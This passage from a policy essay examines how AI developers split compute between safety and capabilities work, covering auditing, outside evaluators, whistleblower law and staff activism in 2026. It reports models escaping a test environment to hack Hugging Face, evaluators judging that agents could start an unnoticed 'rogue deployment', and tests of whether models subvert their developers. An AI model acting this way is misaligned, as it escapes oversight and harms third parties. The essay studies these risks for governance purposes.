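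The random sample of projects is a fairly strong defence against wrong labels. If the company draws 30 projects in proportion to their compute, and a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities is really capabilities work, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45% for one disclosure but 97% over the six disclosures in a quarter. This assumes that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is optimistic when the company writes the descriptions. The sample also can't catch work that was never logged.

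Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional auditing measures, they argue, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even then. The two kinds of misreporting combine like this, if all the hidden compute goes to capabilities research:

true capabilities share = (reported + mislabelled + hidden) ÷ (reported total + hidden)

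Suppose a company reports 100 units of compute, 20 of them for capabilities, but has mislabelled 3 more capabilities units and hidden another 4. The true share is 27 ÷ 104, or 26%, so the report is off by six points. These numbers are invented, but they show that a little cheating can cause an error of that size. If the 6% is a share of total compute, a company that reports 20% could be doing almost a third more capabilities research than it admits. But it could not pass off 66% as 20%, so the method would still catch a company that only pretended to slow down.

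Six points would be far too coarse for checking a safety pledge, since safety's whole share is about that large. But a safety pledge is easier to check than a cap on capabilities research, which requires the auditor to show that no further capabilities research is going on anywhere. To verify that safety teams received a certain number of chip-hours, the auditor only has to find those hours in the log and ask the teams whether they got them. Hidden compute matters for a safety pledge only if the pledge is a percentage, because hidden compute makes the true total larger.

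*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* raises the more basic objection that overall figures, such as the split between training and inference, are not enough to guard against covert development. It argues that a verifier needs evidence of individual jobs that nobody can swap for something else afterwards. Dean and Larsen ask for a log of individual jobs, but the company writes it. However, the paper assumes the hardest case, in which the two sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, also has treaties between states in mind when judging that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that seem verifiable now or soon.

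An auditor the company has let in has help that a hostile state would not have. At Anthropic, for example, the auditor could compare the hours logged with the hours on the chip suppliers' invoices. This would make a large hidden cluster hard to explain, though it would not expose research done on somebody else's account.

Dean and Larsen also want a penalty for false figures. They would first put the disclosure into the safety framework that California requires of large developers, and later move it into financial reports or a law with real liability. They expect this to change behaviour inside the company even before an audit, because a chief executive who has to stand behind a number will want to know that it's right. This fits with an older proposal, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), which recommends a permanent section on AI strategy, governance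 and risk in the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its test is whether a fact is material, which roughly means that it matters to investors. The total compute bill would clearly be material, but the safety teams' share of it might not be.

### What evaluators can see now

The outside evaluators who already work with AI developers mostly study what models can do, whether they might act against their developers' wishes and whether anybody would notice. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit whose access has grown quickly.

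When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared nonpublic information about how they used those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keep running without people knowing.

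This assessment was about model risk, but it touches on compute because a rogue deployment would run on chips that managers believed were idle or doing something else. A complete log of jobs would help evaluators who study rogue agents find such a deployment, and it would also be useful to employees who want to know how the chips are used.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the catastrophic risk of its models automating research. METR came closer to the subject of allocation when it later investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and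 that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the change. METR also analysed what might be holding research back, for which compute is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic redacted that analysis from the public version.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as its own risk assessment teams do. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on "risks, incidents and its practices", but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly criticise those redactions without revealing what they cover.

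OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In the summer it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work on its premises for three weeks. They wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

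| Arrangement | What the outsiders get | What they may publish | Compute allocation covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning, some nonpublic information | A public report | No |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal systems, except model architecture and customer data | Findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute | Possibly, under "practices" |
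| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves | No |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with redactions it can describe | No |

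Apollo's assignment shows how narrowly companies define these jobs. Six people will spend four months testing four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that any attempt would show in their reasoning. These questions are important, but the assignment doesn't cover whether the OpenAI teams working on them have enough chips.

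METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising for checking how compute is divided, because Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor its published measures. METR could repeat the July count under the same rules, for a week that Anthropic didn't choose, and publish one number. If METR disputed a redaction that Anthropic asked for, it could at least tell readers that it had done so.

Outside evaluators also depend on the developers' decisions about compute, which they might be checking. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure the use of a model. OpenAI also supplies Apollo with the compute for its tests. A company that is short of chips can therefore make an outside assessment shallower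 by supplying less compute, without refusing anything in the contract. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who warns of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with access to chips can do the research that holds the companies to account. Published disclosures could sensibly include the compute that each evaluator receives.

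Evaluators' financial ties to the developer are a separate problem. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Financial auditors face a milder version of this conflict, since their clients pay them too, but they work to standards that the client doesn't write.

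### The auditors promised to the White House

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 may eventually supply such standards. Leading AI companies signed it, making voluntary commitments that include using independent external auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

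The reported terms cover who must hire an auditor and by when, but not whether the auditor must look at compute allocation. A company could probably satisfy them with a review of its security and model testing. The standards for internal controls are the most likely to bring compute allocation into an audit, because an auditor who checks whether a safety team can do its job has to ask what resources the team has.

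Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. They also propose levels of assurance so that readers know how much checking supports an auditor's opinion. On this view, setting a quarterly compute budget is a safety decision. Testing a finished model would not have revealed that the Superalignment team's requests for chips had been refused.

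### What an employee can report

Even a perfect log would have missed those refusals, because a log like Dean and Larsen's database records only jobs that ran. Only staff can report an experiment that never got chips. Staff are also there earlier than auditors. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, and that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it.

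A whistleblower can only supply information, usually after the decision has been made. What happens next depends on executives, regulators or the press. Few people will come forward if they expect to lose their jobs, so the law on retaliation matters.

Suppose a developer has promised 8% of its R&D compute to safety research but is delivering 2%, and an alignment researcher has the quarterly budget that proves it.

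California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to protecting employees who report how a developer divides its resources. Its special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An alignment researcher may qualify, but the engineer who runs the scheduling software and has the best figures probably doesn't. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The Act limits catastrophic risks to events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A shortage of chips is not such a danger in itself, so the researcher would have to show that it left a particular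 danger unexamined. That is hard to show because nobody ran the experiment.

The other branch depends on where the company made its promise. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If the 8% is in the framework, delivering 2% is probably a violation, and the researcher can report it. If the company made the promise in a blog post, as OpenAI did in 2023, breaking it is probably not a violation. Falsely claiming later to have kept it might be, if the company presents the compute as part of managing catastrophic risk. Dean and Larsen's plan to put compute disclosures into the SB 53 framework would therefore also help whistleblowers, by making a broken compute promise a breach of law that staff may report.

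SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, so it would not have protected the half-dozen people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's missing compute, even if it had existed in 2024.

The European Union's rules protect more people and allow reports to more recipients. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects a person who goes to the press, for example after an official report has led to nothing. It also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically legal. But a report must still concern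 a rule, and although the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, it doesn't set a share of compute for doing so. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources, including computing resources. A researcher in Paris or Dublin could argue that 2% isn't appropriate. But the code doesn't say how much is, and most of the researchers who would notice a shortfall work in California.

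Federal law offers less so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that it would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill is essentially a national version of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, with safety frameworks, incident reports and reporting on internal use. A broken pledge would therefore meet the same obstacle as in California unless the company had written it into its framework. The bill would also permanently override state law on frontier model safety. If that covered SB 53's whistleblower section, Californian staff would lose their current protection unless Congress replaced it.

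80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November elections, cites signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win supermajorities in Congress large enough to survive a presidential veto. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect staff who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. In the example above, the bill would help no more than SB 53, because a missed compute share is not by itself a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to such a danger.

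Securities law may prove more useful to whistleblowers than any AI law. It protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders. Once Anthropic's shares trade, this could cover an employee who reports a false compute figure in the company's annual report, though the employee would have to believe that the falsehood mattered to investors. Breaking a promise is not fraud, but falsely reporting that the company kept it could be.

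### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

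The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job.

These accounts could both be partly true. Someone who works with an outside evaluator can still send it a document that company policy says should stay inside, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers and METR exchanged and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. None of the whistleblower rules above would clearly settle the dispute. METR is a private organisation, so it isn't among the recipients that SB 53 lists.

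The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety inside OpenAI. They are interested parties, and their fear doesn't show that this happened. But it is plausible, because staff can see that dealing with an evaluator can end in dismissal, whoever was right. Compute budgets are among companies' most closely guarded information, so researchers would have particular reason to keep quiet about them.

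Outside evaluators such as Apollo rely on conversations with staff. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects OpenAI against gossip and perhaps protects employees from being identified. But an employee who tells Apollo about a refused request for chips takes a risk for information that may never be published. OpenAI could lower that risk by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators without asking a manager, including their own team's compute budget.

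## Petitions, refusals and resignations by staff

The people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's missing compute spoke anonymously. In 2026 staff at the same companies began to act together, often in public. They still had no vote on how their employers divided compute, but some were very hard to replace.

### What managers stand to lose

A researcher who wants more compute for safety work can argue with managers, decline to work on a project, speak publicly or resign. A candidate can turn down a job. Managers can ignore arguments because they do the company almost no harm. Refusals, public criticism, resignations and lost recruits do harm it, and managers weigh that harm against what the company would lose by giving way.

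Few people can do this work, so losing them does a developer more harm. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Anthropic's S-1 lists the possible loss of key staff as a business risk, though Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes it as one of the more mundane risks on a long list.

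Compute is expensive even compared with those salaries. Suppose ten researchers ask for more chips, and managers think each researcher would cost $20 million to replace and has a one-in-four chance of leaving if refused. The expected loss from refusing is 10 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $50 million. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 1% of a year's bill is about $400 million. Managers who cared only about money would refuse a request for 1% but might grant 0.1%, or about $40 million.

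All these numbers except the compute bill are invented, and they leave out the effect of publicity. A resignation that embarrasses a company before a share sale could cost it far more than the lost work. Still, judging by these numbers, staff seem likely to win inexpensive concessions more easily than a larger share of the chips. Curi's findings at OpenAI fit that pattern. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson instead attributed the change to how quickly the company's own technology was advancing.

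A researcher who resigns gets one chance to be heard and loses any influence inside the company. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune reported. Safety researchers disagree about whether to do the same. Some advise colleagues to stay at any company with very few safety staff, because each one matters more there. Others reply that a handful of people can do little at a company whose managers don't listen.

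The scarcity may not last. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for each human workday. The more research that agents can do unaided, the less one person's refusal will delay it. For now, agents could have the opposite effect, because a researcher who directs several of them is harder to replace than one who works alone.

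### Candidates with an offer in hand

Candidates have unusual influence between receiving an offer and answering it, because the company has already decided it wants them. Safety-minded people in the industry advise candidates to ask then for specific practices, such as a properly staffed alignment team, and to tell the recruiter if the lack of one is why they declined. The recruiter then has to explain the loss to a manager, and if enough candidates give the same reason, executives hear about it. The evidence that this works is anecdotal.

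Dario Amodei (2026) describes the same mechanism from the employer's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

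Amodei has an incentive to tell this story, since it implies that Anthropic's success makes everyone safer. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some of what job candidates say is insincere. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices it is proud of, so its competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about them, which would help staff who want those practices.

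Compute is harder to bargain over in this way than published practices, because a candidate can see whether a company releases risk reports or lets outside evaluators in, but not how many chips its alignment team received last quarter. The best request is probably to see, in confidence, the team's compute budget for the past year and how much it actually used, and a candidate can learn something even if the company refuses. Candidates for the Superalignment team in late 2023 would have learned a lot from those figures.

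### How much compute ten insiders could win

Safety researchers have tried to estimate what a small group could get from a company that is in a hurry and claims to care about the danger of losing control of its models but does little about it. Their example has about ten concerned people among roughly a thousand researchers. If compute were allocated in proportion to headcount, the ten would get 1% of it.

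The more optimistic estimate, 3%, assumes that much of what the ten want, such as monitoring how the company's own staff use its models, would also look sensible to colleagues who don't share their fears. A sceptic started from the same 1% and cut it to about 0.3%, because the group's work would need fewer chips than a capabilities team's and managers would value it less. The sceptic argued that other researchers would already be doing this work if managers valued it more.

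Anthropic's compute bill is about $40 billion a year, so 0.3% of it is $120 million and 3% is $1.2 billion. The smaller amount would pay for more than 6,000 experiments like the $18,000 one on weak supervision. The sceptic agreed that ten people could do useful safety research with 0.3%.

The nearest real case is the Superalignment team, which had a co-founder in charge and a public pledge but reportedly received only 1% to 2% of compute. This supports the sceptic's view. Ten people with neither advantage would presumably get less.

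The two sides also disagreed about what else the ten would need. The sceptic argued that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. A program that watches coding agents for dangerous behaviour, for instance, has to run inside systems that other engineers maintain and don't want to break. The group would therefore need colleagues' goodwill as much as chips, and a few people skilled at office politics.

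### From the military letters to the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

In February 2026 the Pentagon, then called the US Department of War, wanted AI companies to allow uses of their models that Anthropic had refused. More than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to rule out the same uses: surveillance of American citizens, and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees signed a joint public letter asking both companies to refuse these uses too. These figures come from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was working on a Pentagon contract with the same limits Anthropic wanted. The letters did not address compute, but they brought together employees of competing companies who would sign much larger statements within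 months.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, employees of several developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, with 1,134 names, and thezvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

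The petition was unusual because company leaders signed it too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The petition asked no company to slow down, move compute or do anything else. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later. The petition therefore put little pressure on executives, but it let more than a thousand people see how many of their colleagues shared their worry.

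Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was much more confrontational. In posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* adds that Coxon was 27, had spent three years on pre-training research at the two companies and was leaving the industry. Because Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, the warning was harder to dismiss as a complaint from a safety researcher who had lost an argument over chips.

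Colleagues responded quickly. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in a message quoted by the New York Times. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke up too, and six people told the newspaper that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

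On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would postpone its share sale to 2027 for safety reasons, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in the same week. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin asked those who kept their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. A broken promise of compute would be an obvious case for such a group. A developer would find it harder to refuse a dozen employees who agreed to turn down the same project, or to ask for the same quarterly figure, than to refuse one. But the coalition was a small project when Mishkin announced it, and it helps people organise without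 having the right to bargain for them, which a union would seek.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI reportedly moved between 5% and 10% of its compute to safety work in the autumn. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the share would be between 87,000 and 174,000. If the percentage refers only to R&D compute, which was about half the total in 2025, the range would be about half as large. The amount that went to safety research also depends on what OpenAI counts as safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August the company introduced new monitoring of its models with a compute overhead of about 20%. If the 5% to 10% includes this monitoring, which makes models safer but isn't research, safety researchers may have received only a small part of it.

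Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where only a few months separate the leading American companies.

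Moving a hundred researchers doesn't by itself reallocate any compute. A capabilities researcher who joins an alignment team will probably ask for compute, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the team's budget grew with its staff. If the company repeats its July count, a share well above 6% would show that compute moved with the researchers.

The delay also did not necessarily free compute for safety research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic could also use the chips to serve paying customers.

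Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical still. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see pre-training start. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November, but the S-1 of 26 October had already disclosed that Anthropic had recently put off a pre-training run for more than a month. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to check the dates, depending on what their access covers.

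Anthropic's new 14-day rule got less attention than the delay, but it is closer to a rule for dividing resources. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Safety teams therefore get to use the company's best model two weeks before capabilities teams do. The value of this head start depends on whether safety teams have enough compute to use the model, and on who decides which projects are safety work.

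### Whether staff pressure caused the changes

Staff acted, and companies then moved people and compute, but other things happened in the same months.

| 2026 | Incidents and government action | Staff | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pentagon seeks wider use of AI models | Letters at Google and OpenAI | OpenAI seeks limits in its own Pentagon contract |
| April | – | – | Anthropic starts moving about 150 product engineers to security |
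| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose hacks by their models | Pacing the Frontier | Both companies endorse the petition |
| August | Meta discloses a hack by its model | – | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September | Google discloses hacks by its model | Coxon resigns; staff urge a pause | Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown; OpenAI halts a model's rollout |
| October | – | – | Anthropic's S-1 mentions the training delay |
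| November | – | – | Anthropic announces the delay and staff moves |

The security incidents are the best explanation for the summer pauses. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the growing risks of developing and testing more capable models internally, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Some in the industry credited the petition. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". But the hacks came before both the petition and the pauses, so they could have caused both. Anthropic had started moving product engineers to security in April, three months before the petition.

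Meta is a rough comparison for OpenAI. Its chief scientist signed the petition and its own model hacked another company, but PYMNTS's headline described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. The signature and the incident were evidently not enough on their own to slow Meta down.

The executives' own views are a serious rival explanation for what happened in September. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry shared safety standards. The Straits Times reported this in *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*. Altman expressed nearly the same hope to staff later that week. At the start of the month, Anthropic had also promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about its contribution to coordinated pacing, so Amodei was probably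 preparing his own essay before Coxon's posts. The posts may have brought it forward by a few days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI was advancing drastically faster as it began to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He doesn't mention pressure from staff. His silence is weak evidence that staff had no influence, since few chief executives would admit to giving in to such pressure, and when Anthropic promised to say more, it referred to the letter that many of its employees had signed.

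Amodei says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the November delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No one has shown that a particular demand by employees was the immediate trigger.

Regulation gave companies another reason to act. The Trump administration had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks earlier in the summer and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Curi's sources close to the companies say executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. A company that slows down voluntarily has a better case for writing the rules. Anthropic was also about to sell shares. Its share price rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had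 to buy the stock that day.

Recruitment is a form of staff influence, although it is often listed as a rival explanation. A chief executive who moves compute to safety to keep researchers is responding to the possibility that they will leave, even if nobody has threatened to.

In the clearest case of staff changing a decision, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over safety concerns that its researchers had voiced, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No comparable public evidence links staff objections to a change in how compute is divided. Most likely, the hacks persuaded many executives and employees at the same time, and the petition and Coxon's resignation made it harder for executives to do nothing.

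Staff influence also depends on how safe people feel speaking under their own names. Even in July, before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) stayed anonymous.

### Whose refusal counts

Pacing the Frontier was a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Many people who work on the same models are contractors who write example answers, compare a model's replies and label harmful content, usually for a separate firm that the developer hires. They could not sign the statement unless a developer employed them directly.

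Contract workers have much less leverage than a star researcher. If one of them refuses a task, the contracting firm can usually give it to another the same day. They rarely know how the developer divides its compute, so they can't tell the public about it. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a firm that supplied people to rate the answers of Google's AI, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google said GlobalLogic was their employer.

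Yet contractors know things that researchers may not, such as which harmful answers keep coming back, which languages have few raters, and how many minutes the instructions allow for judging a medical reply. These facts reflect how developers divide budgets and effort, though not compute. Specialists who write test questions, such as doctors or mathematicians, are harder to replace than general raters, so developers might listen if they refused as a group.

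Ordinary office staff at very large companies are somewhere in between. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter in November 2025 that asked, among other things, for working groups in which non-managers would help decide how their part of the company uses AI. Pacing the Frontier drew about as many signatures on its first day, but Amazon employs around 1.5 million people. Amazon could replace most of the signatories far more easily than Anthropic could replace a pre-training researcher.

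The Amazon letter went further than the researchers' petition, because a working group with real influence would take part in every later decision, while a petition affects at most the decision it addresses. The researchers had the leverage to demand a similar role in compute decisions, such as seats on the body that sets the quarterly budget, but in their joint statement they asked the government to act instead.

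## Unions, works councils and employee board seats

Neither the Amazon staff who asked for working groups nor the researchers who signed Pacing the Frontier had a legal right to a say in their employers' plans. Employees in most rich countries have rights to organise and bargain, and in some they elect part of the company's board. Legislators wrote most of these rights with pay and dismissals in mind. How much influence they give employees over compute budgets varies by country, and they give very little in the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters.

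### Acting together under US law

The *National Labor Relations Act* of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to organise. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces it. The Act protects concerted activity, in which two or more employees act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Examples in the NLRB's *Concerted Activity* include circulating a petition, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and going jointly to the employer, a government agency or the media. An employer may not dismiss, discipline or threaten anyone for such activity.

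The Act therefore helps some people who talk to journalists, whom California's SB 53 does not cover. Two alignment researchers who told a reporter that their team was so short of staff that they worked every weekend would have a good claim to protection. Their claim would be weaker if they said that executives had broken a promise to provide chips, since an activity has to concern "employees' interests as employees", according to the NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))*. They would do best to connect the two complaints. Greg Brockman has said that the productivity of OpenAI's teams depends directly on compute, and a researcher whose bonus depends on results has an ordinary employee's interest in the equipment needed to get them.

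Researchers who speak only about danger to the public are less clearly protected. CalChamber, a Californian employers' association, considers it unsettled whether the Act covers political or social speech with no direct connection to working conditions. The NLRB also warns that employees can lose protection by publicly disparaging the company's products without relating the complaint to a labour dispute. A post on X that calls a new model dangerous could count as such disparagement.

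### Researchers who count as managers

The NLRB's *Employee Rights* lists supervisors and independent contractors among the workers excluded from the National Labor Relations Act. Under the U.S. Code, a supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, assign, reward, discipline or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. The head of a research team is almost certainly a supervisor. A researcher who directs only AI agents probably isn't, because agents aren't employees.

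Courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make company policy or put it into effect. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University*. Professors at the New York university had voted for a union, and the university refused to bargain with it. The Court ruled for the university. The professors chose the courses, teaching methods and admission standards, so in the Court's view they determined what the university produced and whom it served. The administration could overrule them but rarely did, and one dean estimated that 98% of the faculty's hiring recommendations took effect. The justices held that managerial status depended on "effective recommendation or control rather than final authority".

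An ordinary researcher at OpenAI, who applies for computing credits and may not get them, has nothing like that control. But if researchers won seats on a panel that recommends how to divide each quarter's compute, and executives nearly always followed its advice, those researchers would look a lot like the Yeshiva professors. The company could then argue that they had lost the Act's protection, so gaining influence over compute could make it easier to dismiss them for organising. Researchers who negotiate for such seats should therefore ask for a guarantee against dismissal in the same agreement.

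### Why companies rarely have to bargain over compute

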